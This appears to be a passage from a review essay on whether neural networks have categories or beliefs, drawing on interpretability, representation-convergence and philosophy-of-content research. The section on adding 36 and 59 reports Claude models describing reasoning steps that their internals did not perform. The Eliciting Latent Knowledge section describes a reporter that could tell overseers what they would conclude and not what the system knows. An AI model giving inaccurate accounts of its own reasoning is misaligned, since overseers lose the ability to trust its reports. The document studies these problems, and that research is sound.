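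The conflicting answers are weaker evidence than they seem. ChatGPT chooses each word at random, according to probabilities that the network computes. Suppose the network gives "Yes" a probability of 60% and "No" 40% when someone asks whether a shadow is concrete. Two conversations will then disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), even though the network computed the same probabilities in both. Köhler and Neuhaus reply that removing the randomness would not help much, since rewording a question without changing its meaning can also reverse the answer. This is better evidence, but it shows only that the model had no settled classification of shadows, whereas it classified monkeys and hammers consistently.

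Nobody seems to have repeated the study on a newer model. The closest work is *Specific Domain Ontology Construction Using Large Language Models* (2026), which used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to build ontologies from a starting concept such as "Coastal ecosystems". GPT-4 produced larger and better-rated ontologies when the starting concept had a capital letter. With GPT-3.5, almost all the starting concepts that produced an ontology of useful size were in Portuguese. Capitalization doesn't change what exists on a coast, so at least some of the differences came from the prompt. Both models are old, and current ones may be more consistent.

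### Whose commitments they are

Under Köhler and Neuhaus's definition, only the text has commitments. They also suggest that their tree approximates the common sense of the millions of people who wrote the training data. If so, the commitments would belong to those people, and the model would only reproduce them.

A model may not pass on a fair sample of the views of the people who wrote its training data. Haghighi, Landay and colleagues (2025), in *Ontologies in Design*, asked GPT-4o for a picture of a tree and got a lone trunk with symmetrical branches and no visible roots. The picture hardly changed when they told it the request came from someone from Iran. A botanist might have included the fungi that exchange nutrients with the roots. After studying four chatbots, they conclude that different views of what exists can be present in the training data and still stay mostly hidden. They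 add that people who rate a model's answers in later stages of training usually choose between a few options, so they can't reward a view that none of the options expresses.

Some of a model's commitments can't come from the people who wrote its training data. Suppose a veterinary clinic asks a model to name a stray dog, and it writes, "Let's call her Biscuit. Biscuit needs a vaccination." Nobody who wrote the training data used "Biscuit" for this dog. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that such new references are easier to explain if the model has beliefs and intentions. They rely on interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it explains its behaviour well. They conclude that anyone who finds this view somewhat plausible should become more confident that models have beliefs, but they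 don't claim to prove the view itself. One could reply that the clinic's staff give the name its meaning by using it for the dog.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) distinguishes a language model from the systems built around it. The model itself is a function that turns a sequence of tokens into probabilities for the next one, and Shanahan finds it misleading to attribute beliefs to something so passive. The word "belief" becomes more appropriate as people embed the model in systems that do more, starting with a chatbot. This usage is reasonable, but a passive function can still rely on categories. For example, the Othello network only predicted moves, and it used the ownership of squares to do so.

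### Adding 36 and 59

A simple sum shows how far a model's statements can differ from what it relies on. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. They approximated parts of the model with a more interpretable network, which had 30 million features (internal patterns that researchers can label, much like the entries of a feature dictionary). They then traced which features influenced which others, and found two main paths:

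- One path works out roughly how large the answer is. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates one for a sum near 92.
- The other works out the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates one for a sum that ends in 5.

Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so the two paths together give the right answer, and neither needs to carry a 1.

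When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its explanation was that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is correct arithmetic, but it describes what happened only if the model carried a 1 at some step, and Lindsey and colleagues found no such step. The model's explanations need not match how it adds because, as they point out, it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but learned to add through whatever adjustments to its weights made its answers more accurate.

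The model also seems to rely on last digits when its text doesn't mention them. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was active when the model was predicting the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, which fits the new feature's label because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

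Their method could have missed a path that carries the one. It gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those results cover a small part of the computation. Kantamneni and Tegmark give a different account of addition in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied three other models and found that these represent numbers along a helix. The two accounts may be compatible. A point on a helix has a height and an angle, and if one full turn covered ten numbers, the height could give the rough size and the angle could give the last digit.

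A model's description of its own reasoning is sometimes accurate. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that a Claude model finding the square root of 0.64 had an internal step for the square root of 64, as its written reasoning stated. When the model had to work out the cosine of a large number, it described a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. A reader who saw only the text could not tell which description was accurate.

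### A family tree for ten words

If answers are unreliable, one can try to get the categories from the activations instead. Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, did this for CLIP, a family of networks that turn pictures and captions into lists of numbers, called embeddings. Training makes the embedding of a picture similar to that of its caption. By "ontological commitment" they mean the concepts, relations and assumptions that a network uses, which is closer to the engineers' sense of the term than to Quine's. Their method has three steps:

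1. Choose the lowest-level concepts, such as "cat", "dog" and "car", and get CLIP's embedding for each name.
2. Join the two closest groups of embeddings, and repeat until everything is in one group. Each group's average becomes the embedding of a parent category.
3. Label each parent with the word whose embedding is closest to that average, chosen from a list of candidates.

Keser and colleagues tested the trees on small photographs of ten kinds of thing. To classify a picture, they started at the top of the tree and at each fork followed the branch whose embedding was closer to the picture's. They compared the accuracy with that of matching the picture directly to the ten names:

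| Network | Wording | Direct match | Through the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (smaller) | "cat" | 70% | 46% |
| ResNet-50 (smaller) | "a photo of a cat" | 69% | 67% |
| ViT-L-14 (larger) | "cat" | 91% | 85% |
| ViT-L-14 (larger) | "a photo of a cat" | 95% | 92% |

The best tree looked sensible to a human reader. The worst one first tested whether something was a vehicle and then whether it was meat. But adding a few words to the prompt made ResNet-50's tree far more accurate without any change to the network.

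The rule for joining groups matters too. Suppose that four names have embeddings along a single line:

| Cat | Dog | Horse | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4.5 | 7.2 |

Cat and dog are closest, so they join first. One common rule measures the distance between two groups by their nearest members. Under this rule, the horse is 2.5 from the group of cat and dog and 2.7 from the car, so it joins the other animals. Another rule uses the farthest members. This puts the horse 4.5 from the group of cat and dog, so it joins the car instead, and the new group might be labelled "transport". The same four numbers can therefore yield different categories depending on the rule.

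Keser and colleagues tried several such rules and several measures of distance, and preferred the settings that agreed best with people's labels for the photographs, which made them more likely to choose trees that resemble human classifications. The candidate labels came from ConceptNet, a database of relations between everyday concepts, and included properties and materials as well as kinds. The procedure also always returns a tree, even for random embeddings.

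High accuracy shows that a tree fits CLIP's embeddings fairly well, but not that CLIP uses the parent categories. CLIP can match a picture directly to "cat" without first classifying it as an animal, and direct matching was more accurate.

In another test, Keser and colleagues added parent categories to the names, so that "cat" might become "animal, pet, cat". With parents from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, the larger network's accuracy fell from 95% to 52%. They take this as a sign that CLIP's knowledge conflicts with WordNet's categories. But they also found that CLIP mostly misclassified the things whose parents had technical labels, such as "non-mammalian vertebrate", which people rarely put in captions, so CLIP may have had trouble with the phrase rather than the category.

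### Turning Amsterdam into a country

An intervention can test whether a model uses a category to produce its answers. In *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?*, Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl (2026) applied the interchange interventions from the logic networks to the language models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They looked for a part of the activations that encodes what kind of thing something is.

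For example, the researchers copied the chosen part of the activations from a prompt about Australia, a country, into a prompt about Amsterdam, a city. If that part encodes only what kind of thing something is, the model should now complete "Amsterdam is an instance of" with "country", but still complete a sentence about which country Amsterdam belongs to with "Netherlands".

The best method, which edited four neighbouring layers of the larger model, changed the first kind of answer as intended 58% of the time on average and left the second kind the same 76% of the time. The test used only questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. For relations between classes, such as one kind being a subclass of another, the best figures were 54% and 59%. A sparse autoencoder did worse, with 47% and 35% on the task with Amsterdam. Airports, currencies and universities were easier to change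 cleanly than food or materials.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models' answers depend on something like a category, but that current methods can't separate it cleanly from other facts. Their standard for separation may be too strict, though. Countries don't normally belong to other countries, so a model that treated Amsterdam as a country might be right to stop answering "Netherlands". The wrong answers would help settle this. If the model answered "Australia", the intervention had probably copied more than the category.

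### From categories to beliefs

Even a clean result would show only that a model distinguishes cities from countries, not that it takes Amsterdam to be a city rather than merely considering the idea. Showing that would require identifying what the philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, calls a propositional attitude, a state such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system, it might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". If it represents that there will be a war, it matters a great deal whether this is a prediction or a goal.

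Chalmers proposes building a "thought logger", a program that would take the facts about a system's computation, and its surroundings where necessary, and list the system's attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might include the goal of winning and 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win. The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined having to work out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means from every physical fact about him. Researchers can have nearly all of this information about a network, though nobody has it about a person.

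Inferring a model's attitudes from its computation requires a theory of what makes an internal state about one thing and not another. Chalmers finds two ideas in most such theories. The first is that a state represents what it carries information about, as when a unit responds to cats. The second is that it represents whatever the system uses it for. Researchers can test for information with probes and for use with interventions. The feature for 6 and 9 in Claude passes both tests, because it responds when numbers with those endings are added, and intervening on it changes the last digit of the answer.

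Current methods fall well short of a thought log. A probe finds only the propositions researchers look for, while a sparse autoencoder can find unexpected concepts but usually not whole propositions. A sparse autoencoder entry that is active when a model flatters a user may also mark a tendency to flatter, even if the model has no concept of flattery. Chalmers finds more promise in a method by Feng and colleagues, which detects names and countries, then tests which of them the model has linked. It can therefore distinguish "Greg lives in Italy and Maria in France" from "Greg lives in France and Maria in Italy", which contains the same concepts.

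A common objection is that networks have no beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that carrying information is not enough for belief, and that even a state that represents something need not be a belief, since beliefs are subject to particular standards of correctness. Chalmers avoids this objection by speaking of "generalized" attitudes, which don't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of 70. This standard is much weaker, but it suits questions about ontology because we can ask what would have to exist for the thermostat's state to be correct without deciding whether thermostats think.

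Another objection is that current models are too unreliable to have beliefs. Chalmers answers that people also make mistakes, and that a model that gives the same answer however the question is worded plausibly has a belief, even if the belief is false. If the answer changes with the prompt, he suggests that the model makes different judgements on different occasions and has no stable belief. This account fits the ChatGPT study's results better than the study's own conclusion does. GPT-3.5 may have had a stable belief about whether monkeys are alive but none about whether shadows are concrete.

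A harder problem is that, according to many philosophers, what a belief is about depends partly on the believer's environment. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a substance other than H₂O. When people there say "water", they mean that substance, even if nothing in their heads differs from ours. If the same is true of networks, two models with identical weights could be committed to different liquids. Chalmers suggests that the log could often contain a description that fits both, such as "the clear liquid around here". The commitment would then be to some liquid or other, not to H₂O in particular.

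Another difficulty is deciding what the entries in the log should be. Chalmers mentions two views of propositions. On one, a proposition is the set of possible situations in which it is true. In Simon's card game, "taking the 4 makes 15" and "taking the top left corner completes a line" are true in exactly the same positions, so a log of such propositions would have the same entry for the player who adds and the player who looks for lines. On the other view, propositions are built out of concepts, so the two players would get different entries, but whoever wrote the log would already have to know whether the player was using numbers or cells.

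## Whether separately trained networks arrive at the same categories

Every interpretation so far has depended partly on the interpreter, who chose the probe, the allowed translations or the size of the dictionary. Comparing separately trained networks might reduce this dependence. If a network trained only on photographs and another trained only on text sort things the same way, perhaps both have learned divisions that exist in the world.

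Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that separately trained networks are coming to represent the world in similar ways. They hypothesise that as networks get larger and learn more tasks, their activations converge on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of things. Photographs and sentences would be two kinds of shadow, and networks would recover the same objects from both.

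### Counting shared neighbours

Activations from two networks can't be compared number by number, since each network has its own units and directions. Huh and colleagues instead compare which items each network places close together. They give pictures to a vision model and the pictures' captions to a language model. For each item i, they find its k nearest neighbours in each model, N_V(i) and N_L(i), and calculate what share the two models have in common:

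score = average over i of |N_V(i) ∩ N_L(i)| / k

For an invented example, suppose that two models place five items along a line:

| | Dog | Wolf | Cat | Van | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision model | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| Language model | 0 | 3 | 1 | 11 | 9 |

With k = 1, the dog's nearest neighbour is the wolf in the vision model and the cat in the language model. The wolf and the cat also have different nearest neighbours in the two models, but the van and the car are each other's nearest neighbours in both, so the score is 2/5, or 0.4. With k = 2, each animal has the same two neighbours in both models and each vehicle has one of its two neighbours in common, so the score rises to 0.8. Both models place the animals near one another, but they differ in which animals are closest.

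The real comparison used 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia, with k = 10. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models included some trained to classify pictures, some trained to fill in missing parts of pictures, and CLIP, which had learned from captions. For each pair of models, Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. Language models that predicted text better tended to agree more with the vision models, especially the more capable ones. The scores reached only 0.16, on a scale where unrelated models would score about 0.01 and identical ones 1. The researchers leave open whether 0.16 is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement.

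They also prove that convergence happens in an idealised case. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together. When such a network has learned as well as it can, the similarity between its representations of observations a and b is, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Suppose dogs appear in 10% of scenes, leads in 5%, and both in 4%. If dogs and leads appeared independently, both would be in 0.5% of scenes. The actual rate is 8 times that, so the similarity is log 8. If every scene has exactly one picture and one sentence, this ratio is the same whether one counts pictures or sentences, so the two networks end up with the same similarities.

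Real pictures and sentences don't correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to see how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves a related result for networks that learn by predicting the representation of one view of a scene from another, provided that the different kinds of data agree on which states of the world count as matching. (*Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) disputes one of the proofs.) This condition is substantial because deciding what counts as the same thing is a large part of having an ontology. Someone who trains a network to treat two photographs of a dog as a match has already assumed that the dog's pose doesn't matter.

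### What survives closer measurement

A high score may reflect the size of the networks. Keeping only the best score from all pairs of layers favours deep networks, since a 24-layer network and a 32-layer network give 768 chances of a lucky match. Measures that use all the similarities at once, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), also tend to give wider networks higher scores, even if the networks are unrelated.

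Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects. They shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, repeated the whole search many times, and counted only the part of the real score above what shuffling could easily produce. After this correction, the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. But models that agreed on which items were neighbours did not agree on the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge only on which things are near each other.

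Even this agreement may be coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out that two models may choose the same neighbours in a small collection only because nothing closer is available. In a larger one, a vision model may find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same model of car. When they increased the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million and kept k at 10, the score for one pair, a vision model and a language model, fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. The score across pictures and text remained stable only when k grew in proportion to the collection, at 1% of its size. As in the example with five items, the models agreed on broad groups and disagreed within them.

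Other researchers have disputed both conclusions. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compares minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the items. Models increasingly agreed on these links too, so the agreement may not be purely local, although it weakened when the distances also had to be similar. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so comparing trees adds little to comparing neighbours. They also found that the trend in CKA keeps its direction after correction if one compares fixed layers instead of the best pair. They conclude that the studies conflict largely because they test for different kinds of agreement, and that whether models converge on the whole arrangement remains open.

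Whether agreement with vision models keeps rising as language models become more able also depends on the captions. Koepke and colleagues found that it levelled off for recent language models on the original Wikipedia data. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that it kept rising with detailed captions written by people. With these captions, language models' agreement with a vision model correlated at 0.66 with their scores on a general knowledge test, compared with 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions. It did not correlate significantly with their mathematics scores. The best pairs of vision and language models scored just above 0.3 for agreement, while pairs of the same kind reached about 0.5.

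Together these studies are good evidence that networks trained separately on pictures and text arrive at similar broad groupings. The evidence that they arrive at similar finer categories is much weaker.

### Moving an elephant between networks

Like probes, neighbour scores show how a network arranges things but not whether it uses the arrangement. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, added an intervention. For each word, they calculated the direction in a network's hidden layer that most increases the network's tendency to produce that word. They used 1,446 words to fit a single rotation from a language model's directions to those of a model that also accepts pictures, and tested the rotation on other words. When they subtracted the language model's "dog" direction from its "elephant" direction, rotated the result and added it to the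 second model's activations for a photograph of a dog, the second model identified the animal as an elephant. Such swaps worked in 91% of tests with language models trained only on text.

The second model had learned from pictures with text, which could explain the match. So Murphy and Brostow repeated the experiment with 19 image classifiers trained without text, on pictures sorted into 1,000 numbered classes. A rotation fitted on some of the class names let directions from each language model influence each classifier on other classes, and vice versa, but the effect was only 20% to 23% as large as that of the receiving network's own direction. The transfer was real but again mostly coarse. About two thirds of the increase in a class's score also went to closely related classes, and the intended class beat all of its close relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance.

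People had also chosen the classifiers' 1,000 classes, and Murphy and Brostow found no such match for vision networks trained without classes or captions. Agreement between networks may therefore partly reflect agreement between the people who prepared the data. Even unlabelled photographs reflect human choices, because people usually photograph things they have words for. Huh and colleagues mention a related worry, that researchers who want human-like systems may steer them all towards human-like representations.

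Similar architecture may also matter. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models were more alike (CKA score 0.864) than trained ones (0.612). The inflation that Gröger and colleagues describe could partly explain this result. The result is also less of a problem for comparisons between pictures and text, because two untrained language models receive the same words, whereas a picture and its caption have almost nothing in common as raw data.

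### Two networks that draw the same skull

Two networks can produce the same output and still be organised differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw a skull. Each takes a point's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the point's colour. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose the pictures they liked while a program varied the networks that drew them. The researchers gave the other network the same architecture, started it from random weights, and trained it in the usual way until its picture looked the same.

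Because the inputs are points on a plane, each hidden unit's activations can also be drawn as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing certain single weights opened the mouth or made the skull wink. In the trained network, the hidden units formed a disorderly patchwork, and symmetry appeared only in the output. Changing any one weight distorted the picture without a recognisable pattern. Kumar and colleagues call this a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network handles one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should be separate interfere with one another.

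To illustrate fracture, suppose a network has to draw eyes at horizontal positions −2 and 2. It could calculate |x|, the distance from the middle, and draw an eye wherever that distance is 2. Or it could have one unit for an eye at −2 and another for an eye at 2. Both networks produce the same face, but changing the 2 to a 3 moves both eyes outward in the first and only one eye in the second, so only the first has anything that corresponds to the distance between the eyes.

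Based on the clinic network, one could object that the trained network might represent symmetry along a rotated combination of units. Kumar and colleagues looked for orderly combinations and also changed the weights in random directions, but the disorder remained.

The skull's implications for large models are less clear. A network that only has to draw one picture gains little from a reusable category, and the convergence hypothesis is about networks that do many tasks. As evidence from language models, Kumar and colleagues cite GPT-3, which added pencils, pens and erasers correctly but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-3 is very old, and they accept that such errors become rarer in larger models, though the fractures might persist inside. The Claude model that used the same feature to add 6 and 9 in ordinary sums and in dates of journal volumes is evidence against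 such fractures, at least for addition.

### Natural abstractions and natural latents

The natural abstraction hypothesis, from the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, is that many kinds of mind will learn roughly the same high-level categories because the world makes those categories useful. Its most exact version concerns latents, the unobserved variables in a model that explain the observations. Informally, a latent is natural if it accounts for everything that several parts of the world have in common and any one of those parts is enough to learn its value.

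Suppose that a coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time. Alice and Bob observe two batches of 1,000 tosses, X₁ and X₂, and Alice explains them by the coin's bias, Λ. The post *calculating natural latents via resampling* gives two conditions, which for two observations amount to:

```
Mediation:    P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)
Redundancy:   P(Λ | X₁, X₂) = P(Λ | X₁) = P(Λ | X₂)
```

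Mediation holds because, once Alice knows the bias, seeing one batch doesn't help her predict the other. Redundancy holds almost exactly, because either batch alone would leave her nearly certain of the bias. With single tosses instead of batches, redundancy would fail. If both biases were equally likely at first, one head would leave a 30% chance that the coin favours tails, and a second head would reduce that chance to about 16%.

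Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove in *Natural Latents* that these conditions let Alice translate her category into Bob's model. Bob might explain the tosses by which mint made the coin. As long as he makes the same predictions as Alice and his variable also satisfies mediation, the bias must be a function of the mint. When each batch determines the bias exactly, this follows because the batches are independent once the mint is known. The bias computed from one batch always equals the bias computed from the other, and two independent quantities that are always equal can't vary, so all coins from the same mint must have the same bias. Wentworth and Lorell also show that, without further assumptions, no more general conditions would guarantee a translation.

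The theorem gives conditions under which ontologies must overlap, but two trained networks may not meet them. A vision model and a language model don't predict the same observations, and no two networks make exactly the same predictions. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the translation is simple. In the orbit experiments, Newton's quantities determine the size of Kepler's ellipse, but through a formula that a linear probe can't compute.

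Wentworth's post *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations*, from November 2025, places this theorem in a wider programme. He asks why a water bottle seems like a natural thing to think of as one object while its left half does not, or, more generally, "why do real-world agents favor some ontologies over others?" He sorts the possible answers under three headings:

- "Translatability Guarantees", which include the theorem about natural latents. Agents may prefer categories that translate well because communication requires them, and because their own categories should still work after they learn more.
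- "Environment Structure". In a gas, small errors in measuring the molecules grow so fast that soon only summary quantities such as temperature and pressure are useful for prediction. That is a fact about gases, so it applies to many kinds of agent.
- "Mind Structure". Perhaps most ways for a network to do well at a task use much the same internal interfaces, so that different kinds of training would produce them. Wentworth adds that this might not be true.

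He writes that all three approaches would ideally give the same answer. A reader of the post was less hopeful about "Mind Structure", because the relations between human concepts change with context, while the interfaces in a network may be fixed. The experiments on neighbours mostly concern this third approach, since they compare what trained networks contain. The skull is a small counterexample to it. Neither result affects the argument about gases, which would hold even if no network had learned about temperature.

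### Goals written in someone else's categories

Alignment researchers care about this because people would have to give an AI system goals in human categories, and the system might use others. Peter de Blanc described one version of the problem in 2011, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. If an agent's goal is defined in terms of states in its model of the world, the goal may no longer refer to anything once the agent replaces that model with a better one. A common example is a machine built to produce diamonds, which its original model describes as carbon atoms in a certain arrangement. If the machine adopts a physics in which atoms are not basic objects, something has to determine what now counts as a diamond. De Blanc proposed translating the goal into the new model, using the mapping between old and new states that best preserves the effects of the agent's actions.

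The Alignment Research Center's 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a related problem, often called ontology identification. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera will show. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system's internal states might track the theft even though the predicted video looks normal. The designers therefore want to train a second program, a reporter, to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" from those states.

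Two different reporters would do equally well in training: one that translates the system's internal states into human terms, and one that works out what a person would conclude from the video. They give the same answers whenever people can judge the situation correctly, which is the only time people can supply reliable training answers. If the system predicts the video without any category close to "diamond", there is also no simple translation for the first reporter to learn. Such a system is less likely if the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, because a physical object such as a diamond is a good candidate for a category that most capable predictors would share.

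### Why a matching arrangement is not yet a shared meaning

Similar neighbours don't show that two networks' categories refer to the same things, although they would be encouraging for this project. Suppose two networks each arrange the seven days of the week evenly around a circle. Counting reflections, one circle can be laid over the other in 14 ways that keep every distance the same, and only one of them matches all seven days correctly. The experiments avoid this ambiguity because people have already paired each picture with its caption, and the score measures how well the two arrangements fit given those pairs.

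A larger network of relations would rule out most of the wrong matches, since Sunday is probably closer to "church" than Tuesday is. *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023) points out that structural similarity is enough to build bilingual dictionaries. It also replies to Newman's objection that structure is too easy to find, arguing that structural similarity can give representations their content if the system actually uses the relations. The elephant experiment provides some evidence that the system uses them, and that the match extends to words nobody had paired.

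But two networks can match each other without matching the world. Two networks trained on nineteenth-century astronomy might both place Vulcan next to Mercury, even though Vulcan doesn't exist. The proof of convergence by Huh and colleagues doesn't show that networks match the world either, because, as they note, its "events" can be any variable that indexes the observations, "with no further physical meaning".

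The vault example requires a finer distinction than any of these measures has established. "The diamond is in the vault" and "the camera shows a diamond" are true together in almost every ordinary scene, so both networks would probably place them close together. A network's category could match the human one on nearly every neighbour and still track the camera image rather than the diamond.

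## What interpretability researchers assume without saying so

A researcher who examined the internals of the system guarding the vault might report that it "has a feature for diamonds". Readers could take "feature" to mean a single hidden unit, a direction in the network's activations, or an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. It is also unclear whether the researcher thinks the system has discovered a kind of thing, or only that "diamond" is a handy label for some of its activations. Interpretability researchers seldom clarify either point in their papers, although the answers affect what they report and which experiment they run next.

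### Four meanings of "feature"

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, distinguish four internal objects that researchers call features:

- a single hidden unit, as in early work on image networks
- a direction in the space of activations, such as the one for "mine" in the Othello network
- an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, now the most common meaning
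- a component of a circuit that contributes to a particular behaviour

Whether a network has a given feature can depend on which of these meanings is used. In the rotated clinic network, a direction carries the number of dogs but neither unit does, so the network has a dog feature if features are directions but not if they are units. The spare unit that held the number of dogs without affecting any output would be a feature if features are units, but not if they are parts of circuits. A dictionary trained only on visitors with one dog and one cat might have an entry for the pair but none for dogs.

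Joshi and colleagues call any subspace of the activations a feature and treat its meaning as a separate question. By that definition, the direction for 0.6 dogs minus 0.8 cats is as much a feature as the direction for dogs. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a feature is a geometric structure in the activations that predicts a concept and also has a causal effect on behaviour related to that concept. This definition excludes the spare unit.

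Researchers also disagree, often without saying so, about what features are like. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) name four assumptions behind much interpretability research: that features are directions, that they are found in particular parts of a network, that each matters for only a small share of inputs, and that complex computations are made up of simpler ones. They hope that a mathematical theory of training will show when these assumptions hold, and they list a formal definition of "feature" among the open problems.

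### Vehicle and content

All four meanings concern something inside the network, but researchers also use "feature" for what that thing is about, such as a curve or a positive sentiment. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend a distinction philosophers have long used between the vehicle, which is the internal signal that does the representing, and the content, which is the condition in the world that it represents. When Claude represents the Golden Gate Bridge, the vehicle is a pattern of activations and the content is the bridge in San Francisco.

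Confusing a representation's vehicle (the internal state that carries it) with its content (what it represents) leads researchers to miscount. A dictionary with 131,000 entries lists 131,000 possible vehicles, but the model may represent far fewer things, since several entries can have the same content. The distinction also helps explain the early Othello results. The claim that the network stored the board nonlinearly was about the vehicle, but it rested on a mistaken assumption about the content. It assumed that the network tracked whether each piece was black or white, when the network actually tracked whether the piece belonged to the current player or the opponent.

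Finding a vehicle doesn't establish what its content is. A direction that is active for pictures of cats might represent cats, or anything cat-shaped. Williams and colleagues cite the philosopher Harding, who used theories of content to examine a popular method that removes from the activations any information about a property that a linear probe can detect. Harding argued that the method can't distinguish the content researchers have in mind from other content that tends to accompany it.

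Williams and colleagues also question the assumption that a network has one correct set of parts. Biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on their question. If networks are similar, it isn't a problem when an entry in a small dictionary splits into several in a larger one. This is a good reply to worries about splitting, but it doesn't explain why two dictionaries of the same size disagree when they differ only in their random starting values, since those aren't descriptions at different levels.

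### Whether networks represent their subjects at all

Some philosophers doubt that the parts of a network have such contents. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, traces some of the confusion to the word "representation". In AI research and neuroscience, it usually means an internal pattern that helps produce behaviour, while in the philosophy of science it means something that stands for a target, as a scale model stands for a bridge. Duede accepts that networks represent in both ways, because people have decided that one input stands for, say, a player's height and the output for points per game.

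Duede doubts that the parts in between stand for parts of the target. In a linear regression, nearly every term stands for some part of the target. Highly idealised models are at the other extreme. For example, physicists have used lattice gas automata to simulate fluids as particles hopping around a grid. These models get the large-scale flow right, but anyone who took the grid literally would draw false conclusions about what fluids are made of. Duede thinks we have no good reason to treat neural networks as anything more detailed than highly idealised models.

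One of Duede's examples is a network that predicts the energy involved in forming a material. The researchers who built it saw that an early layer grouped chemical elements much as the periodic table does, and concluded that the network had learned some chemistry. Duede objects that they had assumed from the start that the layer represents something about chemistry. Each layer transforms the one before it, so at most it represents that layer, just as a photograph of a painting of an orchard represents the painting and not the orchard. Duede adds that changing any weight can alter what many units contribute, so whatever a unit seemed to mean would be an accident of training.

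This argument works best against reading meanings into single units. In the rotated clinic network, neither unit has a sensible meaning, but the direction for dogs still passes the intervention test. The Othello edits are evidence of the same kind from a trained network. They show that there can be good reasons to attribute detailed contents to a particular network, though they don't refute Duede, whose claim is about networks in general.

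Kieval argues in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that standard networks are not scientific representations. On many accounts, a model represents its target only if scientists match its parts to parts of the target and reason from one to the other. People who use neural networks usually skip this step and accept the prediction. On more permissive accounts, a model represents its target if scientists can draw justified conclusions about the target from it. Kieval thinks these accounts either still require someone to interpret the model's parts or make the idea of representation nearly trivial.

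Probes and interventions don't supply the missing interpretation, according to Kieval, who considers them "directed at the wrong target" because they show what information a network uses, not how scientists could reason about the world with it. Kieval's alternative is to build theory into the architecture. AlphaFold 2, for instance, has to estimate distances between a protein's amino acids, and its designers built in the constraint that the direct distance from one amino acid to another can't exceed the distance through a third. Kieval thinks suitable constraints give scientists some reason to trust that the internal states follow the structure of the subject, even if nobody can read them.

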